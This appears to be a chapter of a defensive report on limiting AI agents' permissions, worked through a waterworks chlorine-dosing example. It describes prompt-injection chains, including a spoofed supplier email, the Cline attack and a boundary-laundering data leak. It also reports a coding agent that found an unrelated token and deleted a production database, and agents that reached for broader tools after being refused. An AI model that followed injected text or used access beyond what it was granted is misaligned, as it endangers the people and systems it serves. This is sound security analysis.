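| Tool | The agent may use the service that maps the network but not the one that reaches devices | The dosing screen but not the payment system |
| Function | Read a device's details but not change its settings | Change the target but not the alarm settings |
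| Parameter | Refuse any environment whose name begins with "prod", for live systems | Refuse any target outside 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L |
| Context | Only during an active incident, for at most ten devices | Only while the storm task is open |

The agents have no authority of their own. Each request carries the agent's identity, details of the incident, and a token from the person who started or delegated the work. The agent can do only what all of these permit. The teams that run each tool write its rules in shared files, and colleagues must approve any change.

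In Malik and colleagues' "progressive trust escalation" approach, the controls tighten with the risk of the operation, and an agent doesn't earn more rights through a good record. Agents may read and diagnose under standing permissions. To change a configuration, an agent has to hand the work to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The elevated rights for this work last at most eight hours. The riskiest changes to live systems need approval from several people for each operation, and agents can't start that process.

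In eight months the system recorded no unauthorised writes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. Checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average and refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Most refusals happened at the parameter layer. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, which Malik and colleagues attribute to hallucinated abilities. After the tool teams took over writing the rules in the fourth month, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month.

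The central result is due in large part to the platform's design. Agents could write to monitoring and office systems, but the platform denied them write access to core services and network devices. Those are the most dangerous writes, and a platform that blocks them should record none as long as its checks work. The figure also excludes authorised changes that turned out to be harmful and unauthorised changes that the company's logs did not record.

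The study had no comparison group of similar agents under simpler permissions, so we can't tell how much the five layers contributed beyond the basic ban on writing. The evidence that rule changes became faster is a before-and-after comparison at one company, where staff also gained experience over the same months. Malik and colleagues attribute the decline in refusals to agents learning their limits, but refusals would also have declined if teams had loosened the rules.

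The activity figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports thousands of operations a day for agents and playbooks together, 450 a day for agents, and 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs over an unspecified period. At 450 a day, agents would perform about 110,000 operations in eight months. The figures may use different units, but it is unclear how many opportunities for failure the count of zero covers.

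Malik and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The person who delegates the work must have an active session, which makes night-time incidents hard to handle. The parameter rules match patterns in text, so they can't express every restriction that depends on meaning. The design also doesn't fully address agents that act on each other's output. A wrong setting on a network device can cause a regional outage, but it is usually easier to reverse than an overdose of chlorine.

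### Widening a permission over time

An operator could instead let an agent earn more autonomy. The dosing agent might first recommend targets for staff to enter, then set targets itself between 1.1 and 1.4 mg/L, and later work within the full storm range.

Each step needs a lot of evidence. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent decisions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Suppose the agent recommends three changes a day and staff find nothing wrong in 300 of them, which takes 100 days. Its error rate could still be 1%, or roughly one bad change a month. If each of the 1,474 playbook runs at the cloud provider counts as an independent chance of an unauthorised write, the true rate of such writes could still be as high as about one in 500.

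Storms are rarer, so they provide much less evidence. Ten storms without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about a quarter, and 300 good recommendations on calm days are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the next storm. Simulated storms can add evidence, but they have the drawbacks of any simulator test. The count also restarts with each new model version, unless the utility has reason to think that the old record still applies.

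It makes sense to widen one bound at a time, and to wait to widen the action bound, which separates recommending from acting, until the agent has a record in the conditions where it will act. Progent's rule for changes during a task also works here. Software can narrow a permission at any time, but a person has to approve any widening.

### Why permissions grow

In practice, permissions tend to widen without any such evidence. One reason is that people complain immediately when a permission is missing, but an unnecessary one causes no trouble until someone misuses it. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent can complete a run successfully without using its excess access, so ordinary testing won't expose it.

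People also tire of approving requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while working on one sales project. The permission applies to the tool, not the project, so the agent can later search the user's home folder without asking.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have done the job, and did so substantially more often after a tool had failed. An agent that is refused may therefore try a broader tool, and if one is available, the refusal does little to limit it.

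Finally, the supplier may not offer a narrow permission. This contributed to the loss of PocketOS's database. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had credentials that didn't match, so it searched for others and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token so that software could add and remove web domains on Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds.

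Crane said he hadn't known that the token gave full access to Railway's API, including deletion. Nothing warned him when he created it. Railway's system also didn't ask for confirmation before the agent deleted the volume, where Railway kept the backups too. Crane later said that PocketOS had recovered the data.

The deletion would have failed if the token had had a resource bound covering only domain settings, or an action bound excluding deletion. Nobody had meant to give the agent the blanket permission that IT Brew reported; the token carried whatever rights Railway had attached to it. An operator that carefully limits an agent's own credential can still lose control if the agent can read files containing other people's credentials.

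The agent's instructions apparently didn't help either. The agent's written explanation, which Crane published, included a rule against running irreversible commands unless a user requested them, and a claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. Such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model did something. Whatever led the agent to issue the command, the deletion succeeded because the token allowed it.

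### Authority budgets

Tsipursky, in *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, proposes giving each agent an "authority budget", the maximum delegated power it can exercise without a person's approval. An agent managing a broadband network might read monitoring data and recommend changes, but would need explicit approval to alter traffic routes, reset credentials, change bills or spend money. Permissions would also expire.

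The example lists permitted and forbidden actions, although the word "budget" suggests an amount that an agent can spend. A true budget would need a common unit, so that an operator could add up an agent's powers and compare the total with a limit.

Noyan's study includes such a unit. Each permission scores 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, and all 15 together score 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the trained model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. The score is useful for comparing designs, but it counts one high-risk permission as equal to three low-risk ones, and that ratio is a judgment. It also counts the removal of needed permissions as a gain, so a system that granted nothing would remove 100% of the points.

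Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested whether permissions fit on a single scale, using those that Microsoft and Google publish for programs that use their services. For each task, Xu looked for the smallest set of permissions that would suffice. There was no single smallest set in about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft's service and 3.2% on Google's, because two different sets each included operations that the other lacked and neither could lose a permission and still cover the task.

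For example, one permission that lets an agent read the details of a data project on Google's cloud covers 286 operations, 144 of which can change something. Another that also allows this covers 565 operations, but only 61 of them can change anything. Which permission is smaller depends on whether the operator is more concerned about the total number of operations or the number that can change something.

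Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but it gives level 4 to two permissions that would each suffice for the same task, although one allows 355 kinds of operation and the other 11. Xu also compared pairs of permission sets on four measures, including the number of operations and the number that change data. In 16% to 29% of pairs in the main samples, at least two measures ranked the sets in opposite orders. Xu built the tasks from the companies' own tables rather than from records of real agents, so the percentages may not match everyday use, but the conflict between measures doesn't depend on the exact percentages. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that leading models asked to set permissions both leave out needed ones and grant unused ones, so raising or lowering a single setting would fix one error and worsen the other.

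Permission (d) has the same problem. The utility could allow targets from 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L for one night, or from 1.1 to 1.4 mg/L for a year. The first range allows a larger error, but an error within the second could last longer. An engineer has to decide which is worse for the town, and an authority score would include that judgment without showing it.

Budgets work well for quantities that already have a unit. A broker's credit limit for each customer is a budget in dollars. The utility could limit the total change to the chlorine target each night, the money the agent may commit to spare parts, and the number of emails it may send. The gateway would track each total across all running copies of the agent. The budget would be zero for actions the agent never needs, such as deleting the sensor history. Separate budgets would not account for harm from combined permissions, such as when an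 agent reads a stranger's email and then changes the chlorine target.

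## Limiting combinations of permissions

Even if the waterworks puts sensible limits on each permission, an agent's combination of permissions can be dangerous. An agent that can both read suppliers' emails (b) and change the chlorine setpoint (d) could raise the dose because someone posing as the chlorine supplier emailed to say that the last delivery was weak. With only one of these permissions, the agent either wouldn't see the email or couldn't change the dose. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the general point that each permission in a chain can look harmless, so reviewing them one at a time misses the risk of the whole chain.

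### Older rules against dangerous combinations

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes "separation of privilege" among its principles for designing secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single accident, deception or breach of trust will open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. The nuclear weapons rule is a two-person rule, the strictest form of separation of duties.

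Clark and Wilson brought the idea into commercial computing with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military rules aim mainly at secrecy, while businesses worry more about fraud and error. A company can split a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording that the invoice arrived, and authorising payment. An employee who controls all four steps can invent a supplier and pay it, but if a different employee controls each step, a fake purchase requires a conspiracy. The company's computers enforce the split with a list of which person may run which program on which records.

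Clark and Wilson also required any program that accepts unchecked data from outside to either turn it into checked data or reject it. Ordinary software can do this for a delivery date by confirming that it is a date. A language model can't do it reliably for a paragraph of an email, because the paragraph may contain an instruction that the model follows.

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), made permissions depend on what a person has already seen. They designed the policy for financial analysts who advise competing companies. An analyst can start with any company's file, but after opening one oil company's file, the analyst can't open a rival's. The analyst can still open a bank's file, because the bank doesn't compete with the oil company. Firms now often call this arrangement an information barrier.

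The reading rule alone did not stop confidential information from reaching the wrong analyst. Suppose Ann may read the files of oil company A and a bank, and Ben may read those of oil company B and the same bank. If Ann copies oil company A's figures into the bank's file, Ben can read them there, although neither analyst has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing too, so Ann may not write to the bank's file while she can read another company's confidential information.

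A water utility could apply the same idea to a single agent. The agent could start a session with both (b) and (d) and lose (d) as soon as it opened an email. It would get (d) back only in a new session with an empty memory. Clark and Wilson wanted to stop a dishonest employee, though, while the utility wants to stop an outsider whose text the agent reads.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

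Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named the best-known dangerous combination for agents. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
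- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

One tool can supply all three. A connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report problems, let an agent read problem reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish proposed changes that could expose that code. Outside communication is also easy to overlook. An agent that can load an online image, or show a user a link to click, can put stolen data in the web address. Letting the waterworks' agent look up pump parts online might therefore give it something close to permission (e), to send messages outside.

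The trifecta covers only theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

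An agent that needs all three without starting a new session should not work autonomously. At a minimum, its actions need approval from a person or another reliable form of validation. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail. The developer can block this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it in a test environment without private data, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

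The main reason for such a blunt rule is that filters have a poor record. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. When attackers could adjust their text after each failure, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all of them.

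Willison praised the Rule of Two but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", when an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can only change systems that don't matter, such as an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The rule's protection therefore depends heavily on which systems the operator classes as sensitive. A utility that forgot to list its dosing screen as a sensitive system could satisfy the rule with an agent that holds (b) and (d).

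Limiting permissions only within a single session is another weak point. Many agents have a memory that outlasts a session, so an instruction saved in one session could take effect in a later one, when the agent has different permissions. Meta allows a change of permissions within a session only if it breaks the route from untrusted input to harm. For example, an agent might browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Data can also leak gradually. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, points out in SC Media's *AI agents have forced an infrastructure rethink* that read access to files seems safe until an agent uses it to leak them one legitimate read at a time.

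A company can also forbid particular pairs of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a fixed filter checks the permissions that other software proposes for a task. At the paper's fictional company, an agent may not combine permission to read the database with permission to send external email or make web requests. If a proposal includes both, the filter removes the external permission. This rule is simple to enforce and stricter than a ban on the trifecta, since it applies even when the agent reads nothing untrusted. But removing the permission may make the task fail, and a list of forbidden pairs only protects against combinations that someone thought of.

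### Applying the rule to the waterworks

The five permissions fit Meta's three properties as follows.

| Permission | [A] Untrusted input | [B] Sensitive access | [C] Changes state or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read the sensor history | | Yes | |
| (b) Read suppliers' emails | Yes | | |
| (c) Create work orders | | | Yes |
| (d) Change the chlorine setpoint | | Yes | Yes |
| (e) Send messages outside | | | Yes |

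Five permissions can form 32 sets, including the empty one. Eleven of the sets have all three properties. Eight of these contain both (b) and (d), because (d) involves both sensitive access and a change of state. The other three are (a), (b) and (c); (a), (b) and (e); and (a), (b), (c) and (e). The trifecta applies only to the four sets that include (a), (b) and (e). It does not cover the set containing only (b) and (d), since raising the chlorine sends no data anywhere.

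The count depends on how the utility classifies each permission. Suppliers' emails may contain prices and contract terms, and if the utility treated these as private data, (b) would have both [A] and [B]. Then 14 sets would have all three properties, including (b) with (c). An inspector would need to see these classifications as well as the final list of allowed sets.

The agent's ordinary work also breaks the rule, because it uses (a), (b), (c) and (e) to deal with a worn dosing pump and a late replacement. The utility can avoid the forbidden set by splitting the work into two sessions. In one, the agent holds only (b) and extracts the delivery date from the supplier's email. Ordinary software confirms that the result is a date within the next few months. In the other, the agent has (a), (c) and (e) but no access to email. It receives the date, creates the work order and sends the supplier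 a confirmation. An outsider could still delay the repair by supplying a false date, but couldn't include an instruction with it.

Permission (d) on its own satisfies the rule, because an agent that reads nothing untrusted has only two of the properties. Such an agent could still request 20 mg/L by mistake. Meta lists agents' mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't address, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. So the limits on range, rate and duration are still necessary.

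The table treats sensor readings as trusted, but an intruder might be able to falsify them. Then (a) would also count as untrusted input, and (a) with (d) would have all three properties, although an agent can hardly adjust chlorine without both. A false reading gives an intruder less control than a malicious email, because a number can't carry an instruction to do something unrelated. It can still lead the agent to a wrong dose, so the utility would want a second sensor or a limit that doesn't depend on the agent.

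### When two agents share the work

The utility might try to satisfy the Rule of Two by using two agents. A mail agent with (b) and (c) reads suppliers' emails and creates work orders, but has no sensitive access. A dosing agent with (a) and (d) reads the sensor history and changes the setpoint, but never sees an email. Each agent has only two properties, so the rule allows both.

Then an engineer lets the dosing agent read work orders, so that it knows which pumps are out of service. The request seems harmless, since work orders are internal records. An attack could now go like this:

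1. An outsider emails the utility as its chlorine supplier, warning that the latest batch is weak and that staff should raise the target to 2.0 mg/L until the next delivery.
2. The mail agent creates a work order that repeats the warning.
3. The dosing agent reads the work order and raises the target.

Each agent has used only permissions it holds, and each log shows ordinary work. Between them, the agents hold (a), (b), (c) and (d), one of the 11 forbidden sets. The work order has the same role as the bank's file in Brewer and Nash's example.

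*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* calls this composition, meaning that an agent's reach depends partly on the other agents it can influence, through a shared resource or direct messages. It also describes gatekeeping, in which an agent can't reach something itself but can approve access for others. A help-desk agent that reads emails and can approve logins for the dosing screen should count as holding (d).

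A similar chain has worked against real software. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, summarises Adnan Khan's account of an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool. The attack began with a prompt injection in the title of a problem report on GitHub. The injection reached the agent that sorted these reports and led from there to the production releases that users install. Sorting reports looks low-risk, so an operator reviewing that agent alone might have approved it.

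Bad information can also spread without an attacker. In another hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC, agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. One agent then invents a result, and the agents after it treat that result as true. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the dosing agent.

To apply the Rule of Two to a group, an engineer can draw a diagram with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second can read something the first has written. Untrusted input travels along the arrows, so any agent that can be reached from the mail agent by following them has property [A]. The diagram should include files, databases and shared calendars as well as direct messages. It will still be incomplete if agents find routes that nobody drew, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they used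 an unauthorised message board.

The opposite problem is that the diagram soon covers everything. Emails influence work orders, which influence spare-parts purchases, budgets and schedules. If every record influenced by an email counts as untrusted, the dosing agent can read almost nothing. The utility needs a method that tracks individual pieces of data.

### Tracking where information came from

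Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide what software may do with it. The approach goes back to Denning's work in 1976, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how researchers apply it to agents. Each piece of data usually has an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

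When software combines data, the result takes the stricter label. For integrity, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted. For confidentiality, the label can be a set of permitted readers, and the result keeps only the readers that all the inputs share:

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2)

If engineers and planners may read the sensor history, and engineers and purchasing staff may read a supplier's quote, only engineers may read a summary of both. A gateway can then apply simple policies, such as sending a message only if every recipient may read its contents and changing the chlorine setpoint only if the request derives from trusted data.

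In a basic agent, this quickly stops all work because the model reads everything as one run of text. A single email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the gateway refuses every sensitive request from then on. Researchers avoid this by keeping the email away from the model that plans the work. In the design Willison named the Dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and requests actions but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

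CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this pattern. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fixes every possible step before the system opens any email. Separate software runs the program, passes emails to the quarantined model, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against policies. An email can affect which planned steps the program takes, but it can't add a step.

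*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which leaves planning more open by letting the model choose its next step after seeing each result. When a result would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it under a name such as "email 7" and shows the model only the name. If the model needs something from the stored result, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer.

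### How well it works

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent's developers also used. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the benchmark. Without the policy checks, some attacks succeeded against each design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding the email alone was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, which reasons at greater length. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3% relative to the basic agent.

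Some tasks remain difficult for any such design. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks whose steps are the same whatever the data contains, such as "Send me the supplier's delivery date", from tasks in which the agent must read something to know what to do next, such as "Do whatever the supplier's email asks". No policy can make that second task safe if a stranger can send the email.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with several agents. In their demonstration, a main agent was asked to send Julie a summary of all job applicants. It got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. CaMeL protected all three agents. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't change the main agent's plan, but it was included in the summary, which became part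 of the request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the planted instruction as trusted and emailed the data to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it extends beyond a single test. They consider two or more agents in a hierarchy, where each can call on others below it, and assume that the agents are flexible enough to carry out ordinary requests. If any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data determine an agent's steps, even if each agent is secure alone.

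Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and software blocks any text in it that derives from a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each model under each setup. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

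| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately removed most of the risk, and every attack that still succeeded crossed a boundary between agents. The zero success rates need some caution, because even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true rate for these attacks could still be about 0.4%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, which Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute to possible weaknesses in the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and fixed attacks had made the 12 defences that later failed look stronger than they were. Multi-CaMeL's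 design is stronger evidence for it, because an attacker can't get an email into the instruction channel by improving its wording.

The protection reduces performance. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, because it has to write, run and sometimes rewrite a program for each task. An agent that changes the chlorine target a few times a day could tolerate the delay.

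These tests used CaMeL without any security policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could change an agent's steps. An attacker may also corrupt the data that a legitimate plan uses. If the dosing program's plan is to set the target to whatever value the latest work order recommends, an outsider who controls the work order can set the dose without changing the plan. A policy that allows only trusted data to set the target would stop this, but policies also reduce what the agent can do. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

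Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program starts with a note that reads "rich", erases the note if a customer's balance is low, and then emails an outsider if the note is still there. If the balance is high, the program skips the erasing step. CaMeL labels a value as secret only when a step that depends on a secret actually changes it, so it treats the untouched note as public and allows the email. The outsider learns that the customer is rich. A different leak uses CaMeL's automatic retries, and a program can repeat it to reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

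By design, FIDES doesn't track secrets that leak through the choice of steps, and it can let very small values such as yes or no through its checks, although Costa and colleagues kept this option off in their tests. Even a value this small can be harmful at a waterworks, where one false "yes" to the question "Is this batch weak?" might be enough to raise the dose.

Garby and colleagues built their own system to close such gaps, with a machine-checked proof that labels follow data through every step. An operator can still override a label, but only with an explicit command that an auditor can find. They tested the system only on banking tasks, where it performed about as well as CaMeL without policy checks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

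In all these systems, the guarantee holds only as far as the system tracks the data. The mail agent and the dosing agent at the waterworks share a maintenance system but don't call each other. The maintenance system probably has no field for a label and would return an outsider's text as an ordinary record. The utility would have to add the label to each work order, or restrict the dosing agent to reading fixed fields such as the pump's number and status. A planner who copied a supplier's warning into a new work order by hand would also remove its label.

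### A second agent as reviewer

Another way to guard the setpoint is to split the decision between two agents, as Clark and Wilson split a purchase. One agent proposes a dose and the other reviews it. If each misses one bad order in 100 and their errors are independent, about one in 10,000 will get past both. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in their agenda for the field, *AI Security Priorities*, that it is unsafe to assume independence, because agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same malicious inputs. Two people bring different knowledge to a decision and tend to make different mistakes.

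A modest link between errors removes most of the benefit. If both reviewers miss a share *p* of bad orders and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1%, one bad order in 10,000 would get past independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.1, about one in 900 would get through, and at 0.3, about one in 330, some 30 times as many as with independent reviewers. Using models from two developers might lower the correlation, but Gekker and colleagues' concern about similar training data would still apply.

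These averages also assume that bad orders arrive by chance, but an attacker can try many versions of an email and send the one that fools the model. If the reviewing agent runs on the same model and reads the same email, it will probably be fooled too.

Gekker and colleagues recommend against relying on agents to review each other as a main safeguard. They regard human review, hardware-enforced limits and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property) as more independent. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and one co-founded a firm that makes monitoring tools for agents. The paper discloses this and went through independent review at RAND, a research institute that employs some of the other authors. The argument about shared errors doesn't depend on buying those products.

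A reviewing agent can still be useful if it sees different information from the first agent. At the waterworks, it could receive the proposed target, the current chlorine reading and the river data, but not the emails, work orders or the first agent's explanation, so a sentence planted in those texts would not reach it. An ordinary program that estimates the right dose from the chemistry would be even more independent, because it can't follow instructions in text.

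The utility should also apply separation of duties to the people who set up the agents. The engineer who gave the dosing agent access to work orders created a forbidden combination with one small change. If a second employee had to approve every new permission, using the diagram of all the agents and their shared records, they might notice that such a change could let a stranger's email affect the chlorine dose.

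## Protection that does not depend on the agent

Even a careful engineer can set a permission wrongly, and an intruder may get around the gateway that enforces it. Operators of refineries, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long assumed that the system running a process will sometimes go wrong, so they install separate equipment that stops the process when it does. At the waterworks, such a device would shut off the dosing pump when chlorine reached a dangerous level, whether the cause was the agent, an engineer's typing error, someone using the agent's stolen key or a faulty valve.

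### Separating safety from control

The basic process control system holds doses, temperatures and pressures at their targets in everyday operation. A safety instrumented system is a second set of sensors, logic and valves or switches. It acts only when a measurement crosses a trip point, moving the process to a safe state, for example by closing a fuel valve.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards for these systems. IEC 61508 covers all industries, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Standards like these are voluntary until a law or a regulator relies on them. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, treats the British version of IEC 61511 as good practice in the process sector. The current edition of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026). The requirements described here come from the first edition (IEC, 2003).

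Unless a plant builds its control system to the same standard as its safety system, designers must keep the two separate enough that the control system can't compromise the safety functions. When one system does both jobs, a note in the standard defines independence to mean that neither a fault in the ordinary software nor access to reprogram it can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. The condition on reprogramming matters most for AI agents because it concerns write access. The standard also requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the safety system's logic. After a trip, the process normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it.

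The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance for companies that buy control and safety systems, gives practical reasons for keeping the two separate. Engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems, and they can do so more freely if a change can't affect safety. Separation also makes it easier to test the safety system and restrict access to it. But the guidance describes a drift towards sharing equipment.

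| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing. Networks, controllers and engineers' workstations are separate, and often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between the two controllers |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation |
| Common | The same controller |

In 2017, integrated control and safety systems were increasingly prevalent, while systems of the "common" type were still rare. Suppliers get outside certification for all four arrangements, but the association warns that cyber risk rises with integration. On a shared workstation, access protection in software normally stops engineers from changing the safety program by accident. If an AI agent helped an engineer write control code on that workstation, only a password would keep it from the safety code. That is weak protection, because the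 agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found its token in an unrelated file.

### Integrity levels

IEC grades each safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, the level is a range for the average probability that the function will fail when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
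|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To choose a level, designers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without the safety function and compare this with the frequency they can tolerate. If harm would occur once in 5 years and they can tolerate it once in 1,000 years, the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which falls within SIL 2. IEC advises designers to avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where reasonably possible, because that reliability is hard to sustain in a plant, and suggests changing the process or adding another layer of protection instead.

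The probability depends heavily on testing, since a stuck valve or dead sensor may give no sign of trouble until the day the plant needs it. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a year and staff test the system every T years, the average probability of failure is roughly:

λ × T ÷ 2

If protection hardware develops one hidden fault per 100 years and is tested every year, its average chance of failing when needed is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5 in 1,000, which is SIL 2. If the utility tests it only every four years, that chance rises to 2 in 100, which is SIL 1.

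IEC does not let a designer claim that an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of 10 or more, or assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). No standard gives a comparable figure for an AI agent, and an operator would need years of records to estimate one.

A third edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027 according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, will say more about AI. IEC registered the final text of one of its parts for formal approval in May 2026. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into classes. It applies the standard to class I, which engineers can develop and check by existing methods, and to class II if the developer also meets a separate set of AI requirements. An agent built on a large language model would probably belong to class III, for which engineers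 have no accepted way of demonstrating safety. CISA and its partners similarly write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, partly because it can invent information.

### A layers-of-protection calculation

Engineers combine these probabilities in a layers-of-protection analysis, multiplying the frequency of an error by the probability that each successive layer fails to stop it. The figures in this example are invented.

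Suppose the dosing agent makes two dangerous setpoint errors a year. The controller has a built-in maximum dose, which fails to block the error 1 time in 10. A separate shutdown system, with its own chlorine sensor and a switch that cuts power to the pump, fails 5 times in 1,000. If the layers fail independently, dangerous water reaches the town this often:

2 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years

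Now suppose that a single cause disables both layers in 5% of cases. The frequency becomes:

2 × 0.05 = 0.1 times a year, or once in 10 years

The chance that both layers fail separately adds only about 1% to this. Over 30 years of operation, the probability of at least one harmful overdose rises from about 3% to about 95%.

| Case | Harmful overdoses a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers independent | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
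| The agent can change the controller's maximum, so only the shutdown system protects the town | 0.01 | 100 years |
| One cause disables both layers 5% of the time | 0.1 | 10 years |
| The same, with a shutdown system that is ten times as reliable | 0.1 | 10 years |

The last row shows why better hardware doesn't solve the problem: once a shared cause dominates, the quality of each layer hardly matters. Even a shared cause that operates in only 0.05% of cases would double the original frequency, to once in 500 years.

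IEC requires designers to assess these common causes, for example whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug a sensor. At the waterworks, the most likely common cause is a shared chlorine sensor. If deposits make it read low, the agent raises the dose, and a shutdown system that uses the same sensor does not detect the problem. A technician who calibrates two sensors with the same bad solution creates the same fault in both. A shared login is another common cause, because anyone who has it can switch off both layers.

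An engineer can estimate how often sensors foul, but the 5% would have no clear meaning for a deliberate attack, because an attacker who is able and willing to disable both layers will do so every time.

### What the agent must not be able to change

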